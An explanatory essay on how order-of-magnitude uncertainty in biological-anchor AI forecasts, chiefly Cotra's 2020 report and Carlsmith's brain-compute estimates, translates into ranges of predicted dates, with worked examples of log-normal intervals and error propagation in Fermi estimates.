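# Order-of-magnitude uncertainty in anchor-based AI forecasts and its effect on predicted dates

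## What anchor-based forecasts estimate, and the terms they use

An anchor-based AI forecast estimates when advanced AI will arrive by first estimating how much computation it would take to create. Because nobody has created such a system yet, the forecaster starts from an anchor, which is a figure taken from something that already exists, usually in biology. The anchor might be the computation that a human brain does each second, or between birth and adulthood, or the total that all animal brains have done over the course of evolution. The forecaster uses it to estimate how much computation developers would need, and then estimates the year in which they could afford it.

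The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report written at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used six anchors, and her central estimates of the computation needed to train transformative AI range from about 1e28 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 28 zeros) to about 1e41, a ten-trillion-fold difference. Most people remember the report for its forecast date of about 2050.

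In *Biological Anchors*, a long review of the report, Scott Alexander (2022) admitted he was nervous that four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, even though many of the inputs were guesses that could be off by several powers of ten. He wrote that an optimist would take the agreement as a sign that the methods work, while a pessimist would be more suspicious. Steady growth in the supply of computation could also explain the agreement. When the supply grows by a constant multiple each year, a requirement ten times larger adds only a few years of waiting, so large differences in required computation become much smaller differences in dates. The size of this effect depends on the numbers, and describing them requires a few terms.

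### Powers of ten and probabilities

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number done per second. A machine that runs at 1e15 FLOP/s for a thousand seconds does 1e18 FLOP. Estimates of the brain's computation are usually speeds, in FLOP/s, while the computation needed to train an AI system is a total, in FLOP, so converting between them requires a length of time.

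An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 1e28 and 1e41 are 13 OOM apart. Half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2, so 3e34 is roughly halfway between 1e34 and 1e35 on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. Anchor-based forecasts use this scale throughout because on an ordinary scale all but the largest values would be too close to zero to tell apart. If an ordinary scale from zero to 1e41 were as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, 1e28 would be about 1.5 centimetres from zero.

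Forecasters usually spread probability over a range of values for such a quantity rather than choosing one. These probabilities are judgements, because there is no record of past transformative AI systems to count. The median is the value that the quantity is as likely to exceed as to fall below. A quantity has a 5% chance of falling below its 5th percentile, and the median is the 50th percentile. A 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. A forecaster who gives a requirement a median of 1e30 FLOP and a 90% interval from 1e27 to 1e33 thinks there is a 5% chance that the true figure is below 1e27 and a 5% chance that it is above 1e33.

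These forecasts often use one of two distributions. The first, the log-normal, is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and its spread is given as a standard deviation in OOM. With a median of 1e30 FLOP and a standard deviation of 2 OOM, about two thirds of the probability lies between 1e28 and 1e32 FLOP, and the 90% interval runs from roughly 5e26 to 2e33 FLOP. Values near the median are the most likely, and the true value is as likely to be a hundred times above the median as a hundred times below it.

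A log-uniform distribution gives each tenfold range between two bounds the same probability, so it has no such peak. It suits a forecaster who can name the bounds and little else. If a duration lies between 1 and 1,000 seconds, a log-uniform distribution gives a third of the probability to 1–10 seconds, a third to 10–100 and a third to 100–1,000, with a median of about 32 seconds. Spreading the probability evenly over the seconds themselves would put 90% of it above 100 seconds, which is a much stronger claim than the forecaster intended.

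### A requirement, a supply and the year they meet

Every anchor-based forecast estimates a training requirement, which is the computation needed to train transformative AI with the methods of a stated year. Training is the process in which a neural network adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over a very large number of examples. The forecast must state a year because the requirement changes as methods improve, and Cotra uses 2020. In a later report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson describes the requirement as the amount of computation with which experts in 2020 could have trained the system, if they also had two to five years to experiment with it.

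The supply of compute, which forecasters compare with the requirement, rises for three reasons. Developers spend more money on their largest training runs, each dollar buys more FLOP as hardware improves, and better algorithms get more out of each FLOP. Effective compute is the product of spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. Forecasters can count algorithmic gains as either a lower requirement or a larger supply. If a requirement is 1e33 FLOP and algorithms become ten times as efficient, a forecaster can lower the requirement to 1e32 or count every available FLOP as ten. Either way, the gap between requirement and supply narrows by 1 OOM.

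That gap was very wide in 2020. A dollar then bought about 1e17 FLOP, by Alexander's account, so a training run of 1e33 FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, gives a cost of around a million trillion dollars for a model ten times the size of a human brain that learns tasks lasting days to months. The forecast date is the year in which AI developers can spend enough to cover the cost. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, calls finding that year "a matter of simple division" of the gap in OOM by the yearly growth in OOM. For example, a gap of 6 OOM would take twelve years to close at half an OOM a year.

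These forecasts estimate when a certain training run will become affordable. Transformative AI could arrive later or earlier than that, and Karnofsky gives reasons for both. Developers also need researchers, experiments and a way for a model to practise the right tasks an enormous number of times, and any of these could cause a delay after enough computation is available. Transformative AI could arrive earlier if someone finds a much cheaper method than one enormous training run, or if less advanced AI earns enough money or speeds up research enough. Karnofsky thought the reasons to expect an earlier date were stronger.

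### Moravec's forecast

The method is older than modern machine learning. In the early 1970s, the roboticist Hans Moravec counted switching operations in the brain and estimated that it performs about 1e12 a second, when the computers available to AI researchers managed 1e6. As Moravec (2004) recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he started again in the mid-1980s from the retina, whose function was understood well enough to compare with computer vision programs. Matching its detection of edges and motion took about 1e9 operations a second. He scaled this up by the number of neurons to get 1e13 for the whole brain, and estimated from the historical fall in the cost of computing that a $10,000 computer would reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030.

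Another version of this forecast has an earlier date. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) imagines a conversation with the Moravec of 1988, who puts the brain at 1e13 operations a second and expects strong AI (AI of human-level generality) around 2010, when supercomputers would reach that speed. Both versions require the same computing speed but assume machines at different prices, and that difference alone moves the date by a decade or two.

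In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the character Moravec says that he may be off by an order of magnitude in one figure or another, but that even two such errors in the same direction would shift the date by only about seven years. The reply is that the date depends on the growth of computing power, the growth of knowledge about how to build AI, and the amount of computing power AI would need at any given level of knowledge. Moravec could read the first off a graph, but he knew next to nothing about the other two. His seven-year margin therefore covered errors in the figures he had included, but not in those he had left out. Later events support the objection fairly well. According to Yudkowsky, supercomputers reached 1e13 operations a second in 2008, so the hardware forecast was nearly exact, but no strong AI appeared.

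In a chapter of his 1998 book, Moravec scaled from the retina to the brain by a factor of 100,000 and arrived at 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), or 1e14 operations a second, ten times his earlier figure. He also lowered the price of the target computer from $10,000 to $1,000. Together the two changes raised the required computation per dollar by a factor of 100 (2 OOM), but the predicted date stayed at about 2030 because newer data showed costs falling faster than before.

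### Cotra's six anchors

Moravec compared the speed of a computer with the speed of a brain to estimate when a machine could run a humanlike mind. Cotra estimated when anyone could train one, which takes far more computation. She assumed that a transformative model would run on about 1e16 FLOP/s, and a supercomputer in Japan was already ten times faster than that when Alexander wrote his review. Training such a model was still far out of reach, because it would have to process a huge number of examples.

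Two of Cotra's anchors estimate the training total directly. The lifetime anchor starts with a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s for 1e9 seconds (about 32 years), which gives 1e24 FLOP. Cotra thought that machines would learn less efficiently than children, so she moved the centre of the estimate up by about 3 orders of magnitude. After a further correction for amounts of computation that developers had already used without producing transformative AI, the median is about 1e28 FLOP. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied the 1e16 seconds since the first neurons by a standing population of 1e21 creatures, each with a tiny worm's nervous system running at 1e4 FLOP/s, to get 1e41 FLOP.

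Three more anchors start from the size of a brain-like neural network and estimate how much data it would need. They differ in the effective horizon length, which is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Cotra measures it in subjective seconds, each being the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. Answering customer service calls has a short horizon because a call lasts a few minutes and much of the skill lies in producing a sensible next word. Learning a new trade over several months could have a very long horizon because evolution may have had to select for that ability across whole generations. Cotra called the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in the neural network estimates.

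The genome anchor keeps the brain's processing speed and the long horizon, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5e8, compared with about 3e14 for the neural network anchors. A model with fewer parameters needs less training data, so the estimate of total training compute is low for a long-horizon anchor.

The medians below come from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Each weight is Cotra's probability that the true minimum requirement lies where that anchor implies.

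| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training requirement (FLOP, 2020 methods) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds (up to 17 minutes) | 1e32 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 1e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 1e3 to 1e6 subjective seconds (up to 12 days) | 3e34 | 30% |
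| Neural network, long horizon | 1e6 to 1e9 subjective seconds (up to 32 years) | 1e37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| All of the above too low | No biological basis | None | 10% |

Accounts of the report contain small discrepancies. Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights of the short and long horizons, which are 20% and 15% respectively in Cotra's own text. Alexander gives a range of seventeen OOM, while the table spans thirteen, because he uses the lifetime anchor's raw value of 1e24.

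Cotra described the weights as matters of judgement and expected them to differ from person to person. She regarded the long-horizon neural network as a cautious default, with about an 80% chance that it or something needing less compute would suffice. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5%, partly because it implied that companies could already have trained transformative AI, or very nearly, for sums they could easily afford.

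### The published dates

Cotra combined the weighted anchors with projections of spending, hardware prices and algorithms, and estimated a 10% probability that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050, which Epoch AI notes avoids implying too much precision. Karnofsky's summary rounds differently, to more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

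The full distribution is much less precise than the single year people remember. Its 10th percentile and median are 21 years apart, and its 90th percentile falls after 2100. Part of that upper tail comes from Cotra's assumption that transformative AI would not arrive this century if every anchor were too low. Cotra gave that case a 10% probability, which capped the probability of arrival by 2100 at 90%.

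Alexander wrote in 2026 that a date centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", mainly because effective compute had grown faster than Cotra assumed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the central estimates of compute-based models now fall in the 2030s.

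## Putting a range on a single biological quantity

All of Cotra's anchors except the evolution anchor depend on the same figure, the amount of computation that a human brain does each second. For this figure, Cotra relied on *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), in which a colleague, Joseph Carlsmith, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do every cognitive task that a brain can do, given the right software. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists, and used four methods, which he describes as back-of-the-envelope calculations.

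### Four ways to estimate the brain's computation

The method Carlsmith trusted most counts events in the brain and assigns a number of FLOP to each. A brain has about 1e11 neurons, which send electrical pulses, called spikes, to each other through junctions called synapses. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020), a summary of the full work, estimates that the brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses and that an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so between 1e13 and 1e15 spikes arrive at synapses each second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each arrival. One FLOP covers a simple model of the spike's effect on the next neuron, and the higher figure allows for complications. Multiplying the low figures gives 1e13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ones gives 1e17.

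The same range allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron to compute whether it fires. Carlsmith expected many computational neuroscientists to consider the models at the top of that range more detailed than necessary. He was less sure about learning, which changes the synapses over time, and thought it was one of the likelier reasons the upper half of the range might be needed. Some evidence suggests a requirement well above the range. It took Beniaguev and colleagues a very large neural network to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron, and 1e11 copies of that network would need about 1e21 FLOP/s. But if neurons are noisy and redundant enough, modelling each one may be unnecessary, and less than 1e13 FLOP/s would be enough.

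Another approach takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scales up to the whole brain. Moravec did this with the retina, which he estimated at 1e9 operations a second. The brain is 1e3 to 1e6 times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, which implies 1e12 to 1e15 operations a second for the brain. But Moravec's figure covers only detecting edges and motion, and the retina also does things like anticipate movement and adapt to changes in lighting. Newer neural networks that predict the retina's output suggest 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, four or five orders of magnitude above Moravec's figure. Carlsmith gave these networks little weight because nobody had shown that they needed to be so large.

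Carlsmith repeated the exercise with the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, uses about 1e9 FLOP per image, or 1e10 FLOP/s at the ten images a second that people can recognise. To scale this up, he had to guess what share of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much more computation the classifier would need to match human vision. He tried shares from 10% of the whole visual cortex down to 1% of its primary area, and multiplied the computation by factors from 10 to 1,000. He admitted that the factor of 1,000 was "basically just pulled out of thin air".

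Physics might provide an upper bound on the computing power needed to match the brain. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a brain runs on about 20 watts. An ideal computer with that power supply could do about 7e21 FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit, or about 1e19 FLOP/s if each erased around 500, as current multiplier circuits do. The bound is not strict, because in theory a computation can erase very few bits, and the brain need not do anything resembling a FLOP. Carlsmith still thought the requirement was unlikely to exceed 1e21 FLOP/s, partly because the brain's components seem to use far more energy than the physical minimum.

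The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, estimated that a V100 graphics processor, which does about 1e14 FLOP/s, moves data at least as fast as a brain. If the two are similarly well designed, the brain may do no more computation than the V100. AI Impacts, a research group, used a benchmark that measures how quickly a machine crosses from point to point when searching a network. Leading supercomputers do 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each crossing per second, and the group applied that ratio to spikes in the brain.

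| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain | Carlsmith's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting events | Spikes arriving at synapses | 1e13 to 1e17 | Plausible; he gave it the most weight |
| Known task | Edge and motion detection in the retina | 1e12 to 1e15 | Incomplete, but perhaps a useful rough guide |
| Known task | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 1e16 to 1e20 | Weak evidence for a higher figure |
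| Known task | Image classifiers and the visual cortex | 1e13 to 3e17 | Weak evidence that 1e13 to 1e17 is not much too low |
| Energy limit | 20 watts and the cost of erasing bits | 1e19 to 7e21 | The requirement is unlikely to be higher |
| Communication | Data movement in a V100 | 1e14 or less | Not checked in detail |
| Communication | Network searches by supercomputers | 1e16 to 3e17 | Not checked in detail |

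### From several estimates to one range

The lowest and highest figures in the table are almost 10 OOM apart. Instead of averaging them, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, put the chance that more than 1e21 is required below 10%, and called the range from 1e13 to 1e17 plausible without giving it a probability. A forecaster who needs a complete distribution still has to choose much of its shape.

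If the forecaster treats 1e13 to 1e17 as the 90% interval of a log-normal distribution centred on 1e15, the standard deviation is 1.2 OOM. The chance of needing more than 1e21 FLOP/s is then less than one in a million, which is far more confident than anything Carlsmith wrote. If the forecaster keeps the median but puts the full 10% above 1e21, the standard deviation rises to 4.7 OOM and the bottom of the 90% interval falls to about 2e7 FLOP/s, five million times slower than one V100. Nothing in Carlsmith's evidence supports a lower tail that long, but a log-normal distribution is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so lengthening the upper tail lengthens the lower one equally. His statements fit a skewed distribution better, with a longer tail above the median than below it.

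The experts could not narrow the range much because they disagreed about which model of the neuron should be the default. Some started from simple models and asked for proof that more detail matters, while others started from the full complexity of the cell and asked for proof that any of it can be left out. Better measurements might not settle this. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor. Although they could observe every part of the chip, the methods did not meaningfully describe how it processes information. Carlsmith also warns that the people who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates, which would shift the whole range without widening it.

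### From a brain to a model

A forecast needs the size of a model that engineers could train, which may be very different from the size of a brain. Cotra began with 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain and assumed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need ten times as much, because network designs at the time seemed less sophisticated than the brain. Some of the support for such adjustments comes from Christiano's earlier comparison of human inventions with their natural counterparts, in which the inventions typically used 1 to 3 orders of magnitude more energy and cost 3 to 5 orders of magnitude more to make.

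David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective, objected to this kind of evidence. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on his comment that Cotra's reference points included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. This is a serious problem for the adjustment, because Cotra defined the training requirement by the methods of 2020. Alexander wondered whether everyone had missed this problem. Schneider-Joseph quotes the estimate as about 2.5 OOM worse than the brain, give or take 1, which does not match the single OOM in Cotra's account of the neural network anchors. The difference matters because, by Cotra's reckoning, each extra OOM in the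 model's speed adds about 2 OOM to the training requirement, since a larger model also needs more training data.

To estimate the data, Cotra needed the number of parameters as well as the speed, so she considered how often a network uses each parameter. A typical network takes 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each forward pass, or run from input to output. She then estimated that a transformative model would make 0.1 to 10 forward passes a second. People speak about 2.5 words a second and read about 4, so a model that handled one piece of text per pass could match them with a few passes a second. Human reaction times of 100 to 250 milliseconds suggest 4 to 10 passes a second, while the firing of synapses suggests 0.1 to 2.

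Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 1e16 FLOP/s would have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 1e15. Cotra chose 3e14, or about 30 FLOP/s per parameter, because developers would try to limit the number of parameters to reduce the data they need. This figure is close to the number of synapses in the brain, which serves as a check.

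She then simplified by fixing the ratio of computation to parameters at 30, although by her own reasoning it could lie anywhere within 4 OOM. This gave the parameter count the same distribution as the model's speed, shifted down by 1.5 OOM, so its width leaves out the uncertainty in the ratio. Some existing designs already departed from the usual ratio. GShard, a language model from 2020, uses only a small fraction of its parameters on each pass, and a chess program like Deep Blue does an enormous amount of computation with very few learned parameters.

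### The evolution anchor

The evolution anchor multiplies a length of time, a population and a computing speed per animal. Almost all animals have neurons, so Cotra dated the first neurons to the split between animals and other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is nearly 2e16 seconds, which she rounded to 1e16. For the population, she used nematodes, tiny worms of which 1e20 to 1e22 are alive at any time. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so she assumed 1e4 FLOP/s for each worm. At that rate, 1e21 worms do 1e25 FLOP every second and 1e41 FLOP over the whole period.

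Cotra thought larger animals probably did not change this total. Seven billion human brains, at 1e15 FLOP/s each, perform about 7e24 FLOP/s, almost as much as the worms. But the human population has been this large only very recently, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same over evolutionary time. She therefore treated the average ancestor as a nematode.

Even the speed of a worm's nervous system, which seems the safest of the three inputs, is uncertain. Biologists have had a complete map of the worm's 302 neurons since 1986, but Carlsmith reports that by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Researchers had therefore not shown that 1e4 FLOP/s, or any other figure, was enough.

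Cotra also had to decide how the amount of computation in evolution relates to the amount developers would need. She kept the median at 1e41, although she thought engineers could easily improve on natural selection in some ways, such as by using smaller populations or a less noisy measure of fitness, which would be a reason to lower it. She called this "an easy fudge" to compensate for leaving the forerunners of neurons and the computation needed to simulate the DNA of early animals out of her count. Lowering the median by several OOM would also have put it below her estimate for the long-horizon neural network, which seemed strange for a hypothesis that assumes a less efficient search. The anchor's position therefore depends partly on calculation and partly on a decision to keep the anchors in a sensible order. Around that median, she used a standard deviation of about 5 OOM, skewed towards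 lower values.

### Objections that move the anchor

Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects criticisms of the 1e41 figure and tries to estimate how much each would change it. Several critics object that natural selection needed an environment as well as brains. Jennifer Lin, for instance, argues that rerunning evolution would require a complex environment, a range of possible brain designs to search, and simulated bodies to connect the brains to the environment. Cotra counted only the brains. She expected running a model to take more computation than running its surroundings, though she was not certain.

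The size of the correction depends on how detailed the environment has to be. Doubling the budget of 1e25 FLOP/s would raise the anchor by only 0.3 OOM, and the extra computation would provide 2e10 FLOP/s for each square metre of the Earth's surface, or about a fiftieth of a V100 for every 100 square metres. This might be enough for simple physics, but it gives each worm only 1e4 FLOP/s for everything it touches and senses. If each worm needed 1e11, the anchor would rise by 7 OOM to 1e48. Ahuja and Schmidt gave up after spending about 15 hours trying to work out the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve. The most extreme estimate they list is 1e60 FLOP, for simulating the whole Earth at the level of molecules.

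Ege Erdil objects that Earth may have been lucky, since observers exist only where intelligence evolved, and it may have evolved faster here than in a typical attempt. Ahuja and Schmidt estimate that this effect could be as large as 6 orders of magnitude, which would raise the anchor to as much as 1e47.

A forecaster can set an upper bound without counting animals by estimating how much energy the Earth received from the Sun over the period and converting it into FLOP. Erdil used the theoretical minimum energy from Landauer's principle for the conversion and got 1e45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt considered that too generous, since living things use much more energy than the minimum. They substituted the efficiency of a human brain, which gave 6e40 FLOP, and then that of a whole human body, which gave 2e40. Both are below Cotra's figure, and they proposed 2e40 as a tighter upper bound for the anchor.

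A rough check does not reproduce these numbers. The Earth intercepts about 1.7e17 watts of sunlight, or 1.7e33 joules over 1e16 seconds. A brain that does 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5e13 FLOP from each joule. The product is nearly 1e47 FLOP, about 6.6 OOM above the proposed bound. At the same efficiency, 6e40 FLOP would take only around two centuries of sunlight. Ahuja and Schmidt must therefore have used an energy total far smaller than all the sunlight that reached the Earth, and they published the work as an unpolished draft that might not be fully fact-checked. Unless there is a good reason for the smaller total, the bound should not narrow anyone's range. Even if it is right, it lowers the anchor by 0.7 OOM, which is small compared with a standard deviation of 5.

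### Measurement, meaning and relevance

Some of the width of these ranges comes from ordinary measurement error. The number of synapses in a brain is uncertain by 1 OOM and the average firing rate by another, and together these account for half of the 4 OOM between 1e13 and 1e17. The nematode population is uncertain by 2 OOM. Biologists could reduce all three uncertainties with better measurements.

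Counting would not remove the other 2 OOM in the brain estimate, which come from the number of FLOP allowed for each spike. That number depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge across a river that has only one other bridge. A builder could study the old bridge and conclude that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but could not learn the smallest number that would work. If the old bridge is made of steel, it is not even clear what "the equivalent number of bricks" means. Similarly, a brain estimate can describe a sufficient amount of computation, the minimum amount, or the amount needed to copy the brain's inner workings, and these could differ by many OOM. Ahuja and Schmidt make the same kind of distinction for evolution, between the computation that evolution actually took and the computation people would need to imitate it with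 modern tools. The estimates of 1e60 and 1e41 are of very different quantities, so averaging them would make little sense.

The largest part of the width comes from doubt about how closely the biological figure should match what developers need. This is clearest for the genome anchor. Cotra thought there was little doubt about the number of bytes in the human genome, but she still allowed about 3 OOM on either side, none of it for measurement error, when she used that number as a parameter count.

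The lifetime anchor is similar. Cotra called her upward shift of 3 OOM somewhat arbitrary and added a standard deviation of about 5 OOM. Part of her evidence for the shift was that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on the equivalent of about 100 human lifetimes of reading, and the game-playing system AlphaStar on about 10,000 lifetimes of play. A better estimate of the brain's speed would hardly narrow this distribution. Critics who consider the biological figures irrelevant to AI would not accept any width as enough.

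Cotra based the total spread of about 5 OOM on her beliefs about progress in algorithms rather than adding up these parts. When a reader suggested a standard deviation of 3 to 5 OOM for the comparison between brains and neural networks alone, she replied that she found it easier to think about the final spread in the training requirement. She had aimed for roughly 5 OOM either way on top of the anchor, then divided it between the size of the model and the amount of data it would need, giving more to whichever seemed less certain. She also did not want the range of model sizes to be too wide, because a very small model would in effect belong to the lifetime anchor and a very large one to the evolution anchor, and she wanted to keep those hypotheses separate.

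Choosing the total uncertainty first is a reasonable way to express a judgement, but it means that the width Cotra gave to model size is not independent evidence about model size. Doubling that width and leaving everything else alone would also raise the total above what she intended, and even a perfect measurement of the brain would give her no clear reason to lower the total.

### Writing down a range on a logarithmic scale

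Part of the confusion in such forecasts comes from loose descriptions of the range. "5 OOM either way" could mean a standard deviation of 5 OOM, which gives a 90% interval more than 16 OOM wide. It could also mean that the 90% interval ends 5 OOM from the median, which gives a standard deviation of about 3 OOM. The following steps avoid this ambiguity and expose some inconsistencies.

1. Name the quantity, its unit and its conditions. "FLOP/s needed to run a transformative model trained with 2020 methods" is specific enough. "The computing power of the brain" is not.
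2. Choose the ends of the 90% interval first, as powers of ten. A forecaster might choose 1e12 and 1e18.
3. Find the median by imagining a bet. If betting that the true value is above 1e15 seems as attractive as betting that it is below, then 1e15 is the median.
4. Compare the two halves. Here both ends are 3 OOM from the median, so a log-normal distribution fits, and dividing the full 6 OOM by 3.3 gives a standard deviation of 1.8 OOM. If one half were much longer than the other, the forecaster would need a skewed distribution.
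5. Check the middle. A standard deviation of 1.8 OOM implies a 42% chance that the true value is within a factor of ten of 1e15. A forecaster who finds that too confident should widen the range.
6. Check the ends against the methods that received little weight. Suppose the forecaster gives a 10% chance that the neural networks of the retina are the right guide, and spreads that probability evenly on a logarithmic scale over their range of 1e16 to 1e20. Half of it lies above 1e18, which already uses up the 5% allowed beyond the high end and leaves nothing for any other way of being wrong. The high end has to move up.

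## Multiplying uncertain quantities

The evolution anchor, which multiplies three rough figures, is a Fermi estimate, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who often estimated unfamiliar quantities by multiplying several guesses he could justify separately. The results are frequently more accurate than the individual guesses would suggest, because some guesses are too high, others are too low, and the errors partly cancel. They cancel much less when the same mistake enters the calculation more than once, which may happen in Cotra's neural network anchors.

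### The square-root rule

Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so errors measured in OOM add too. If one factor is 1 OOM too high and another is 0.5 OOM too low, the product is 0.5 OOM too high.

To find the typical size of the combined error, call the two errors a and b and square their sum, which gives a² + b² + 2ab. If the errors are independent and neither leans high or low, the positive and negative values of 2ab cancel on average, leaving a² + b². A standard deviation is the square root of the average squared error, so the standard deviation of a product, in OOM, is

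s = √(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

with one term for each factor. Suppose a Fermi estimate has five factors, each typically wrong by a factor of 2, or 0.30 OOM. The product is typically wrong by 0.30 × √5 = 0.67 OOM, which is a factor of about 4.7. If all five errors went the same way, the product would be wrong by a factor of 32.

When the factors differ in uncertainty, the most uncertain one largely determines the total. Standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 OOM combine to 2.06, so the second factor hardly matters. Cotra gave the evolution anchor a standard deviation of about 5 OOM. If 1e20 to 1e22 is a 90% interval for the number of nematodes, that factor has a standard deviation of about 0.6 OOM, and knowing the exact number would lower the total only from 5 to 4.96.

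The rule also shows how cautious Carlsmith's range for the brain was. Its width of 4 OOM, from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, is the sum of the widths for synapses (1 OOM), firing rate (1) and FLOP per spike (2), as if every error went in the same direction. If these were independent 90% intervals, the 90% interval for the product would be √(1 + 1 + 4) = 2.4 OOM wide, from about 6e13 to 1.7e16, and the chance of a value below 1e13 would be about 0.4%. Carlsmith never called them 90% intervals, and he had doubts that none of the factors covered, so the extra width is reasonable. But a forecaster who multiplies the ends of several 90% intervals and calls the result a 90% interval has made it much too wide.

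### Where the rule fails

The rule requires every factor to have a finite error. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if a factor might be zero, no standard deviation in OOM can describe the possible mistake. A standard deviation also can't describe the mistake if one of the factors is irrelevant to the answer, or if the forecaster leaves out a necessary factor, as Moravec did. Cotra gave a separate weight, outside the multiplication, to the possibility that every anchor was too low.

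Independence fails more often. A forecaster who hopes for a certain answer can nudge every guess slightly in that direction, and five nudges by a factor of 2 again make a factor of 32. Partial dependence has a smaller effect. For two factors with correlation ρ, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely their errors move together, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is

s² = s₁² + s₂² + 2ρs₁s₂

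If each pair of the five quantities has a correlation of 0.5, the typical error rises from a factor of 4.7 to about 15.

Errors can also be negatively correlated, which makes the product more certain than the rule implies. Suppose a biologist has a good measurement of the total number of spikes arriving at synapses each second, and divides it by a poor count of the synapses to estimate spikes per synapse. If the count is too high, the estimate will be too low by the same factor, and multiplying the two gives back the good measurement.

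### Cotra's formula

For the neural network and genome anchors, Cotra estimated the training requirement with a product:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model does per subjective second. In an example of hers that Epoch AI repeats, a language model that runs a thousand times faster than a brain but also reads a thousand times faster does not have a higher F than a person. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds in one data point.

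The rest of the formula, K × P^α, is the number of data points. P is the number of parameters, α determines how quickly the number of data points grows with P, and K is a constant multiplier. Doubling the parameters doubles the data needed if α is 1 and multiplies it by about 1.7 if α is 0.8.

Cotra's median requirement for the medium-horizon anchor is 3e34 FLOP. With F at 1e16 and H at about 3e4 subjective seconds (8.8 hours), this implies about 1e14 data points, or one for every three of the model's 3e14 parameters.

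Giving P the same distribution as F, shifted down by 1.5 OOM, sets the probability of each value of P but not the correlation between P and F. If they are perfectly correlated, an error of 1 OOM in F changes the product by 1 OOM through F and by α OOM through the data, for a total of 1 + α. With α at 0.8 and a standard deviation of 2 OOM for F, the product has a standard deviation of 1.8 × 2 = 3.6 OOM and a 90% interval almost 12 OOM wide. If a simulation draws F and P independently, the square-root rule gives a standard deviation of √(2² + 1.6²) ≈ 2.6 OOM and a 90% interval about 8.4 OOM wide.

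Cotra's reasoning supports the wider result, because she derived P from F by assuming a steady ratio between them. Drawing F and P separately would often pair a very large F with a small P, the kind of unusual design she was trying to exclude.

The standard deviation also depends on α. According to *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, published measurements of such exponents are noisy and often differ widely, but the most careful one for language, DeepMind's Chinchilla study, gave a value of 1. With that value, every error in F would count twice, and the standard deviation would be 4 OOM with joint draws and 2.8 OOM with separate ones.

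K and α are also linked, because forecasters estimate both from the performance of existing models. Any reasonable pair of values has to give about the right data requirement for those models, so if α is too high, K will be too low. The two errors cancel for models of similar size, but they cancel less fully as the forecast moves to much larger or smaller ones. Suppose the measurements centre on models with 1e9 parameters. An error of 0.1 in α would then change the data requirement by about 0.5 OOM for a model with 3e14 parameters, but by almost nothing for the genome anchor's 7.5e8.

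Cotra gives this as a secondary reason why the genome anchor has a narrower distribution than the neural network anchors. Her main reason is that she started with a single figure for the size of the genome, whereas her figure for the brain was already a wide distribution. In the genome anchor, P also doesn't depend on F, because the parameter count comes from the genome, so an error in F should count only once.

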